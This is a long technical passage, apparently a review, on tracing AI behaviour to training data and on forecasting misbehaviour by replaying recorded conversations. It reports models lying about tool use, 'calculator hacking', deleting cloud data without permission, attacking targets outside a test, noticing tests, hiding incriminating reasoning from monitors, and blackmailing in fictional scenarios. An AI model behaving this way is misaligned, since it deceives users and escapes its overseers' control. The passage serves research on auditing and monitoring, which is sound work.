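When nearly every retrained agent disagrees, the tie-breaking rule strongly affects the attributions. The two Seaquest clusters whose removal changed the data summary least received 57% of the attributions. Deshmukh and colleagues report similar attributions with a second learning algorithm, but the disagreement rates in the two algorithms' tables are identical to four decimal places for all eight clusters. Separately trained agents are unlikely to match so exactly, so one table probably repeats the other's figures by mistake.

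Trying more clusters also raises the chance of naming a false cause, just as testing more explanations does. If removing any tenth of the data changes a particular decision 10% of the time, regardless of which records are removed, and these changes are independent, then a method that tries ten clusters will wrongly name at least one as a cause in 65% of cases (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

A reader should therefore ask for two controls, each repeated with several random seeds. Retraining on all the data measures how much the decision varies between runs, and retraining after removing the same number of records at random shows whether losing that much data of any kind would have had the same effect. If the robot starts slowing for forklifts in nine of ten retrainings without the human drivers' records, but in only one of ten after random removals, those records are probably responsible for its earlier failure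 to slow. The auditor would learn very little from counts of four and three.

These controls do not help when records are redundant. If two teams of drivers both ignored forklifts, removing either team's records leaves the other's. The robot may keep ignoring forklifts in both tests, and the method would attribute the habit to neither team. To detect this, the auditor has to remove both teams' records together.

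### Attributing decisions to shorter segments

A single delivery can include driving down a corridor, waiting for a forklift and docking, so attributing a decision to the whole delivery is not very informative. Deshmukh and colleagues cut their longer runs into pieces of 25 or 30 steps, but pieces of fixed length can still split one behaviour or combine two.

Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, look for the points where behaviour changes. Their data came from partially trained agents. A neural network assigns each step one of a limited set of codes, based on the states and actions up to that point. The method then groups the codes by how often one follows another and how similar they are. Consecutive steps whose codes belong to the same group form a segment, such as "filling oxygen" or "moving left" in Seaquest.

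To explain a decision, the researchers train a separate imitation model on each group of segments. They then run every model on the situation the agent faced and attribute the decision to the group whose model chooses the action closest to the agent's.

This shows that the decision resembles a recorded behaviour, not that the behaviour caused it. Rishav and colleagues never remove a group and retrain the agent. Their evidence is mainly a set of examples, and several groups have vague labels such as "exploration variety". Searching for similar behaviour can also miss the cause. A robot may brake for forklifts because its training data contained collisions in which drivers did not brake. The search would miss those records because they show the opposite action.

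### Replaying an edited log

D'BEAST, the method of Irfan and colleagues, can find such records. It works on a driving agent that keeps its value estimates in a table, with one entry for each pair of situation and action. Each training step updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, the maximum is over the actions available in the next situation, and α is a step size that shrinks as the same entry receives more updates. Since this is simple arithmetic, the researchers can replay the whole training log, leave out any update and calculate the resulting table exactly. They can also keep an update but remove the penalty from its reward, which separates the effect of an experience from the effect of being penalised for it.

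The log includes the agent's own exploration, the rule-based teacher's demonstrations, and the teacher's occasional interventions near pedestrians. "Bad experiences" were updates that involved a collision, leaving the road or a lesser hazard. On the full driving task, the trained agent reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. Removing the bad experiences, or only their penalties, reduced this to zero.

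Bad experiences made up 22% of the updates in that part of the log, and Irfan and colleagues did not test removing the same number of ordinary updates. Some of the collapse may therefore come from losing so much data. Data loss cannot explain the result of removing only the penalties, because all the updates remained. In two of the earlier training stages, removing only the penalties did more harm than removing the experiences themselves. A dangerous action without its penalty still earns the usual reward for progress, so the agent may come to prefer it.

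The method also explains single decisions. The researchers took 47 decisions that an altered agent made shortly before it failed, and in which the trained agent would have acted differently. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that, if removed or stripped of their penalties, would make the trained agent choose the failing action. They found such a group in 46 cases, and in 25 of those a single experience was enough. In one example, the trained agent steered left and braked because it had once driven straight on in the same situation and left the road. It preferred braking by 6.14 points. Without that experience, it preferred driving straight on by 1.49 points. When only the penalty was removed, it still preferred braking, but by 0.48 points.

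In 29 of the 46 cases, the responsible records were earlier attempts at the rejected action. A search for similar behaviour would miss these records.

Removing the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed a decision. This is a weak control, because those experiences came from other situations and so mostly updated other table entries. Removing ordinary experiences of the rejected action in the same situation is a stricter test, and it changed 6 of the 26 decisions where such experiences existed. Many decisions on the full task were also close to ties, so removing a small group of experiences could easily change them.

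Replaying a log with one experience deleted is different from retraining the agent without that experience, because the experience also affected what the agent did next. Suppose a robot that learns by trial has a near-miss in the yard on Monday and so uses the corridor for the rest of the week. If an auditor deletes the near-miss and replays the log, the log still contains the later corridor trips. If the robot had learned nothing on Monday, it might have returned to the yard on Tuesday, had another near-miss and learned to avoid the yard a day later.

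Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, proves that the two calculations can have opposite signs. In one example, a learner tries the worse of two options and gets no reward. With the later data held fixed, removing this experience seems to help the learner. But getting no reward pushed the learner towards the better option, so without the experience it would have collected worse data and ended up worse off. The gap between the two calculations becomes small when each update changes the policy only slightly and every action keeps a reasonable probability.

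Replaying the log generally cannot show what the changed learner would have done. An auditor can estimate this by importance weighting if the learner affects later data only through its action probabilities, those probabilities are known, and the log covers the actions the changed learner might have taken. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has no influence on the data, so an auditor who removes a record and retrains is answering the same question as one who replays the log without it.

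### A planted behaviour in a language model

Retraining a large model for every group of records usually takes too much computation, so researchers often estimate influence from gradients. A gradient is the direction of change in a model's parameters that increases some quantity fastest. If training on a record moves the parameters in a direction that also makes a behaviour more likely, the record gets a high influence score for that behaviour.

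*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents that keep collecting new data. Hu and colleagues score only the records from the latest round of training, since a record's effects on later data are hard to trace, and they acknowledge that the scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation. *RL-IF* (2026) aims to estimate effects on later rounds too. In six simulated tasks, dropping the records that Hu and colleagues' scores marked as harmful let agents match ordinary training in 20–67% fewer rounds, while dropping records at random made training worse. But a score can help to filter data without correctly identifying what taught the agent a particular behaviour.

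Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested this with a behaviour whose cause was known. The test suite, BehaviorTrace, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The model first learned the association from ten examples. It then went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and during the first 200 it received a bonus for some of the responses that contained "QZXBT". A good attribution method should pick out these rewarded responses.

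Several gradient methods seemed to succeed. Nautiyal took each method's highest-scoring responses, as many as there were rewarded ones, and counted how many had really earned the bonus. One control ignored the planted behaviour and ranked training steps only by the size of their gradients:

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the behaviour | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
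| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

Gradient size alone reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat the best targeted method in two of the three runs. The training algorithm compares responses to the same prompt and learns only when their rewards differ. The bonus created such differences, so large gradients marked the steps in which the model was learning something. Among those steps, every method did about as well as chance, which was unavoidable because all the responses in a step shared one combined gradient.

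Nautiyal then calculated a gradient for each response separately and scored each method by how often it ranked a response containing "QZXBT" above one without it, so guessing would score 50%. Ranking responses by the probability the model gave them did at least as well as the gradient methods. After Nautiyal corrected for this, the direction of the gradient scored 49%, 62% and 63% in the three runs, and its size scored 73%, 52% and 74%, so which one did better depended on the run. When Nautiyal generated fresh responses from the second run's model, the score for direction fell from 62% to 53%, no longer clearly better than guessing.

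Retraining without the rewarded responses gave clearer evidence. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, it reduced how often the model produced "QZXBT" on 20 test prompts by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other responses at random did not change the rate. This control matters because results varied even between models trained with identical settings, which produced the word on 100%, 40% and 70% of the prompts in the main experiment.

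BehaviorTrace does not test attribution to another agent's data. Its training responses came from earlier stages of the same model. The logs did not contain the text of these responses, so Nautiyal generated new ones from a saved early version for the response-level test. Records from several agents could make it even harder to distinguish influence from probability. A model may assign a higher probability to its own earlier writing than to other agents' writing, and a method could then separate the records by author instead of by influence.

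### Causes in training and behaviour in deployment

If all these controls confirm that the robot ignores forklifts because of the human drivers' records, the operator knows which data to replace. But the auditor still does not know how often the robot will meet a forklift. The same trained robot could work at one site with forklifts at every crossing and at another with none. The explanation for its habit would be true at both sites, but the near-miss rates could be very different.

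Summaries of attributions also depend on how often each situation appears in the log. Suppose one cluster accounts for all the robot's decisions at forklift crossings and no others. If these are 10% of the recorded decisions but 60% of the deployed robot's, an auditor who used the log would put the cluster's share at 10% instead of 60%. The cluster percentages that Deshmukh and colleagues report likewise depend on which situations they chose to explain. A method can also attribute decisions in situations the agent hardly ever reaches, as with most of the cases in D'BEAST.

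OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several of its models began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the data sets it checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing the creature words than to other answers to the same problem. OpenAI also found many of these words in GPT-5.5's training data, and explained that training on earlier models' answers can reinforce a habit. It does not report retraining a model without the reward, so the evidence for the cause is strong but indirect.

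The company had to look at real conversations to find where the habit appeared. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. An auditor who knew that the reward applied only to the Nerdy personality might have expected the habit to disappear when the personality did.

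## Replaying recorded conversations through a new language model

OpenAI found where its models' goblin habit appeared by examining real conversations after release. Deployment Simulation, which it published in June 2026, provides similar evidence before release by replaying recorded conversations through the new model. The new model's reply is on-policy, but the *prefix*, the recorded conversation before it, is off-policy because an older model wrote the earlier replies and the user was responding to them.

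### How Deployment Simulation works

The method of Williams and colleagues has five steps:

1. Sample prefixes. Pick user messages at random from the older model's recent traffic, keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Generate replies. Have the new model answer each prefix in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Look for new problems. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
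4. Count misbehaviour. For each tracked category, a language model grades every reply using fixed instructions. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. Compare with reality. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic.

Developers usually choose safety-test prompts because they are likely to cause trouble, so a model's failure rate on them does not show how often it fails in ordinary use. Random sampling from real traffic avoids this problem, but the traffic is still the older model's. Let p(h) be the probability that the new model misbehaves after prefix h. Then:

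- Real rate = Σ (share of h in the new model's traffic) × p(h)
- Forecast = Σ (share of h in the older model's traffic) × p(h)

If the test environment is realistic, the replayed conversations differ from the new model's real ones only in how often each kind of prefix occurs. Suppose the new model invents a search result in 1% of its replies when the prefix already contains an invented result, and in 0.1% otherwise. If 2% of the older model's prefixes contain one, the forecast is 0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.118%. If the new model's own behaviour raises that share to 10%, its real rate is 0.19%, about 1.6 times the forecast.

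Importance weights could correct the shares, but each weight would include a ratio for every word of every earlier reply. The weights would therefore vary too much to be useful, as they do for other long runs. Williams and colleagues use the old prefixes unweighted. They also generate only one reply per prefix, because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments. The replay therefore cannot be used to measure how small differences compound over a conversation.

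The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 categories. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as hate, and the other nine mostly concerned misaligned behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool.

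The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the best test of the method because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes, whereas the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. They registered a first version on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and a second on 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at its real rates until the next day.

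### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates across 60 pairs of category and release, measured on a log scale, which compares rates by their ratios. The median error was a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, the forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

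The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the log-scale correlation between the forecasts and the real rates is about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4, with no simulation, gives about 0.87.

Williams and colleagues therefore compared Deployment Simulation with two alternatives. One was Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test for disallowed content, which uses real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Across the three transitions between releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

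Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model failed any of its extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, replay's lead narrows to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10 for Challenging Prompts. But the extremism result also illustrates an advantage of replay. If every model passes a test, we can't tell from it which model is worse, but a large sample of ordinary traffic may still contain some failures.

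There is weaker evidence that the method also predicts GPT-5.4's actual rates better than Challenging Prompts does. For the version registered before release, the probability of doing at least this well by luck was 13%. It fell to 0.6% with the April version, then rose to 4.7% when Williams and colleagues corrected errors they had found after seeing the outcomes. They say the final figure should not count as confirmation.

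The other alternative was to assume that every rate would stay the same. Deployment Simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so it had no overall advantage. Its successes and failures were both large, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
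| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast captured the tripling of lies about tools, which an auditor who assumed no change would have missed. But it was 21 times too low for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. An operator who trusted the forecast would have expected calculator hacking to almost disappear, but it tripled.

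Williams and colleagues emphasise that the method did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the assumption of no change in 8 of those 11 categories, compared with 3 of the other 9. However, nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. The comparison also favours the method, because the assumption of no change is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every category selected this way.

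The graders' errors can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. If they miss half of a model's lies both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate.

The audit for new problems has succeeded in only one case, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it by replaying conversations from GPT-5, which did not show the behaviour. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even if 200,000 replayed prefixes produced no failures, the zero-event rule described earlier would only put the rate below about 1 in 67,000.

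### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the older model's prefixes are unrepresentative or because the test environment is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues separated these errors after release by also having GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic:

- A is the misbehaviour rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's prefixes, which is the forecast.
- B is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from its own traffic in the test environment.
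- C is GPT-5.4's real rate.

The total error, A ÷ C, equals (A ÷ B) × (B ÷ C). A and B differ only in their prefixes, so A ÷ B is the error from using another model's conversations. B and C both concern GPT-5.4's own traffic, so B ÷ C is the error from the test environment.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 (21 ÷ 2.5). The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this.

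The result is encouraging for researchers who have to work from another model's conversations, but it comes from two closely related models with similar users. Williams and colleagues warn against applying the result to a model with substantially new abilities, because few of the old prefixes will contain requests that depend on those abilities.

The two errors can also cancel out. If the prefixes double a rate and the environment halves it, the forecast will be right, but the next one may be badly wrong if only one error changes. Developers should therefore check the environment separately. They can do this before release by having the older model replay its own conversations and comparing the resulting rates with its known ones.

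Last month's traffic is also probably a better source of prefixes than last year's. For a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, though some of this variation may come from changes to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models.

### Replaying agents that use tools

Coding agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and external services. If the new model acted on live systems, it could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. This simulator had access to the record of the original run and read-only access to network services. It could also look up past responses from similar tools and run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time.

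The researchers used about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. They showed a judge model two endings for the same run, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The simulated ending fooled the judge 11.6% of the time with none of the additional information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, about what guessing would give. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so the test was not simply easy.

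The original run is less useful to the simulator when the new agent takes a different path. If the old agent never opened a particular database, the simulator may have to invent what the new agent finds there. A judge may find the invented result plausible even if the real database would have returned an error, and when agents misbehave, an unexpected error is often the cause.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

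Outside auditors rarely have a developer's private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll sampled about 100,000 conversations, had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared misbehaviour rates in these replies with the models' real rates across 19 categories.

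The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. On three of the models, Williams and colleagues found that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private traffic. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use these predictions to find categories worth investigating, but not to certify that a rate is below a limit.

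Predictions were much worse for six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report that raw errors were about 37 times larger in these categories than in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few involved the tools and long tasks that allow such misbehaviour.

The figure of 37 probably reflects a few extreme misses, because the six categories make up most of the eight misalignment categories, and the mean error across those eight in the same study is only 3.6 times. Given WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking, one of the six, at close to its real rate.

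Outside auditors usually also cannot see a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Hiding it from the grader raised the mean error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0 times and roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. A confident answer looks the same whether or not the model expressed doubts while reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by having a language model judge their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For 11 of the models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. This may mean that ordinary conversations reveal a tendency towards serious misbehaviour, or that common failures, such as invented facts, determine both rankings, and Sheahan and Carroll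 do not know which. They had no private traffic from the other companies, so they could not check whether the ranking matches how those models behave in use.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts but has reported few checks against real traffic. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated rates of disallowed content by replaying conversations from GPT-5.4. When it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it could not fairly check those estimates because it had changed the simulation too much. A developer can avoid this by keeping a copy of the old graders and software until it has checked the forecast.

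For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, OpenAI had both the new model and GPT-5.5 answer the same GPT-5.5 prefixes and compared the results. This removes any error from the test environment that affects both models equally. If the test misses two-thirds of each model's lies because of the environment, real rates of 30 and 60 in 100,000 will appear as 10 and 20, but the forecast will still show the rate doubling. The comparison will be misleading if the environment causes the test to miss only one model's lies.

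OpenAI also measured the environmental error by having GPT-5.5 replay its own traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content, about 40% fewer harmful replies about mental health, 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% less misrepresentation of completed work. It treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing about 20 categories. Chance alone would produce about two such changes in that many categories, so some of these four may not be real.

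OpenAI checked the forecast for its own staff's coding against the model's real internal use. In the replay, GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real use. This supports the method, but some of the prefixes came from a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test did not rely only on another model's records.

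OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company used the same approach for its next generation, replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's replays and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The card's account of this forecast does not compare it with Astra's misbehaviour in real coding work after release.

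Some of the reduction may have occurred because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect. The monitor judged misalignment from the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI found in separate tests that Astra's contained less incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 60% of Astra's, the true counts would be about 81 and 57, a reduction of 30% rather than 53%. An auditor would need the real detection rates to interpret the forecast.

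Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the improvement, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

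A low rate in ordinary work may not apply to unusual situations. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. Astra sometimes recognised that the environment was simulated, so it might have behaved differently with real targets. Few everyday coding tasks resemble these challenges, so a replay of everyday tasks would probably miss the behaviour.

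### Whether models notice text they did not write

Williams and colleagues tested whether replays look artificial. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. In each group of standard evaluations, it labelled at least 98.9% of conversations as tests. However, the replays used GPT-5.2's own prefixes, so the result does not show whether a model would detect that another model had written its earlier replies.

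Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this directly. They asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie games and blockbusters, and kept the questions on which a model's answer stayed the same through seven rewordings. They then inserted text that the model had not written. It could be part of the model's reasoning, the opening of its answer, or a complete earlier reply, and in the main tests it argued for the option that the model usually rejects. The researchers measured two reactions:

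- Detection: when asked, the model says that someone inserted the text.
- Resistance: the model returns to its usual choice, whether or not it says anything about the text.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned its own text. With stronger prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Models often resisted without detecting anything. Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08) across all the models and kinds of insertion.

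An unfamiliar style mainly increased detection, while an unfamiliar preference mainly increased resistance. Resistance therefore doesn't prove that a model recognised the text as foreign. Someone who usually prefers indie games might go back to them after reading a case for blockbusters, whoever wrote it.

In more realistic transcripts, how well a model recognised its own work depended heavily on the setting. Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished its own coding runs from other models' fairly well but did little better than chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 did better on chats than on coding. Some of the apparent recognition came from accidental clues. One piece of test software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence. Removing the tags substantially changed how often Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing the messages.

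When Wang and colleagues replaced earlier replies in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever commented on the replaced text without being asked about it. An auditor therefore cannot take a model's failure to object as evidence that it found the replay convincing. The auditor can ask the model afterwards whether it wrote the earlier replies, and ask the same question about conversations in which it did.

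Models can also react to another model's text in ways that don't show in their replies. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is high when many next words are plausible and low when the model strongly favours one. They had five models from different developers answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's entropy as it read every answer. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Overall, they report entropy three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text.

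The effect comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, since a model without that training did not show it. It was also absent in the smallest models, which have about two billion parameters. Surprise seems to be part of the cause. An unexpected word raises a model's entropy, its uncertainty about the next word, and another writer's text contains more unexpected words. When G. and Lindsey increased the model's internal signal for surprise, its entropy rose too.

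When a model explicitly judged whether someone else had begun its answer, it relied on a different process, comparing the answer with its stored representation of the question. G. and Lindsey could reverse the judgement by changing that representation, even after the model had finished its answer. Changing only the part related to surprise had no effect. A model may therefore identify the earlier replies as its own and still continue them less predictably than replies it had actually written.

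In Deployment Simulation, the comparison of A with B already includes any such effect, because GPT-5.4 was given GPT-5.2's replies in one case and its own in the other. A and B never differed by more than a factor of about 2.5. The effect might be larger in WildChat, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies in a style that may be less familiar to newer models.

### Probes trained on other models' text

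An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity to detect a property such as uncertainty or deception. Training one takes many labelled examples, and collecting these from other models is often easier than waiting for the deployed model to misbehave. The probe then learns what the deployed model's internal activity looks like when that model reads text written by other models.

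G. and Lindsey give a reason to doubt that such a probe will work equally well on the model's own text. They found directions in a model's internal activity that track its uncertainty and surprise. The directions for the model's own text were almost at right angles to those for another model's text, even in the same chat format. A linear probe measures activity along one direction, so its reading barely changes if uncertainty shifts the activity at right angles to that direction.

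They measured these directions rather than the accuracy of any probe, and a property such as deception might look the same in both kinds of text. An auditor should therefore test a probe on labelled examples that the deployed model wrote, because a probe could score highly on more text from other models and still fail in use.

### Editing a model's reasoning

To investigate why a model acted, an auditor can edit its chain of thought and see whether the decision changes. If a model blackmails someone after writing that it wants to survive, the auditor could replace that sentence with an expression of doubt. But the edited text is off-policy, meaning the model did not generate it, so the model may treat it differently from its own reasoning.

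In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of editing with resampling. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing, they inserted sentences that might discourage it from doing so, such as ones that raised ethical concerns. They wrote some of these sentences by hand and took others from another model or from the same model in a different context. To resample, they had the model continue its own reasoning many times from the same point and kept continuations that expressed the intended idea.

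The off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on how often the model went ahead with the behaviour. The resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and some eliminated it. In the blackmail scenario, 25–28% of the off-policy sentences had no visible effect on the reasoning around them, compared with 11% of the resampled ones.

An auditor who used only handwritten edits could therefore wrongly conclude that ethical doubts do not influence the model. But the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of authorship, because the researchers matched sentences by general meaning, and a resampled sentence may also contain a more specific alternative, such as a person the model could contact instead.

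A model can also correct inserted text. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) inserted errors, false facts and irrelevant text into nine models' correct solutions to mathematics, science and logic problems. The models usually still reached the right answer, though irrelevant or misleading text could more than triple the length of their reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning preserved its content but lowered accuracy, because it removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" that help models catch mistakes. Auditors who tidy up a model's reasoning before replaying it may therefore change the model's behaviour.

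A stated motive can also have little effect on a decision. Macar and colleagues took 20 chains of thought from each of four models, all of which led to blackmail, and resampled them 100 times from every sentence. A model could make the same point again after a sentence was removed, so they kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared, then compared the model's decisions with and without it.

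Statements about self-preservation took the fewest attempts to remove, about one to four, and removing them had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Removing sentences in which the model planned what to do had a larger effect. An auditor who read only the reasoning might mistake the statements about self-preservation for the cause of the blackmail.

This does not rule out self-preservation as a motive, because something can influence a model's reasoning without appearing in it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then copied increasingly long sections of them into prompts without the hint. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The effect usually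 built up gradually rather than coming from a single sentence.

An older model's replies could influence a new model in the same way during a replay, even if no single reply looks wrong. An auditor can check for this by separately analysing prefixes that contain only a user's opening message, before the older model has replied. If the new model misbehaves much more often in longer conversations, the older model's replies are a possible cause. But longer conversations may also involve harder requests, so the auditor should have the new model write the earlier replies itself in some of these conversations and see whether the difference remains.

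## Choosing new runs to fill the gaps

Suppose the delivery robot's auditor has 1,000 trips by last year's robot, 900 through the corridor and 100 through the yard, and can pay for 100 new ones. This year's robot takes the corridor on 20% of trips, the yard on 75% and the loading dock, which last year's robot never entered, on 5%. The new trips could come from several sources, and the choice determines how much the combined records are worth:

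| Source of 100 new trips | Corridor, total | Yard, total | Dock, total | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's robot | 990 | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice of route | 933 | 133 | 33 | 231 |
| This year's robot | 920 | 175 | 5 | 266 |
| Designed to fill the gaps | 900 | 188 | 12 | 308 |

The first row stays at zero however many trips the auditor adds, because last year's robot never enters the dock. With the logs alone, the overall near-miss rate could lie anywhere in a range of 5 percentage points. With 12 dock trips, the standard error from the dock's part of the estimate is at most 0.7 points.

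New runs can also help far more than extra logs where the logs already have some coverage. In the original example with only two routes, sending 100 new trips through the yard would raise the effective sample size from 155 to 308. Last year's robot would need almost 1,000 more trips to produce the same increase, because only one in ten of its trips goes through the yard. *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Tucker and Joachims, 2022) proves that there is no upper limit on how much a single new record can reduce the variance. A new example of an important action can help more when that action is rarer in the logs.

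### How CAD designs new runs

Li and colleagues call new test runs *probes* and choose them with a method named CAD (Flow-Constrained Audit Design). It works as follows:

1. Estimate the environment. Count how often each action in each state led to each next state. If the records contain no example of an action in some state, treat every next state as equally likely.
2. Estimate both occupancies. For the logging policy, count visits in the logs. For the deployed policy, use its action probabilities and the estimated environment to calculate where it would be after one step, two steps and so on.
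3. Choose an occupancy x for the probes that minimises the mismatch between the deployed policy and the combined records: Σ (deployed occupancy)² ÷ (data already recorded + number of new runs × x).
4. Convert x into a policy. In each state, an action's probability is its share of the visits that x assigns to that state.
5. Run this policy for part of the budget and add the results to the records.
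6. Re-estimate everything and design the next round. After the last round, estimate performance from all the records, using occupancy weights.

In step 3, x must satisfy the balance condition that estimators of occupancy weights use, because a robot cannot appear in the dock without travelling there. Step 4 works because any occupancy that satisfies this condition belongs to some policy. The minimisation is also convex, so standard software can find the best answer without getting stuck at a local minimum.

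The repetition matters because the first design relies on an estimate of the environment from the logs, which contain the least information about the places the probes need to reach. Li and colleagues used three rounds. More rounds would allow more corrections but leave fewer runs in each.

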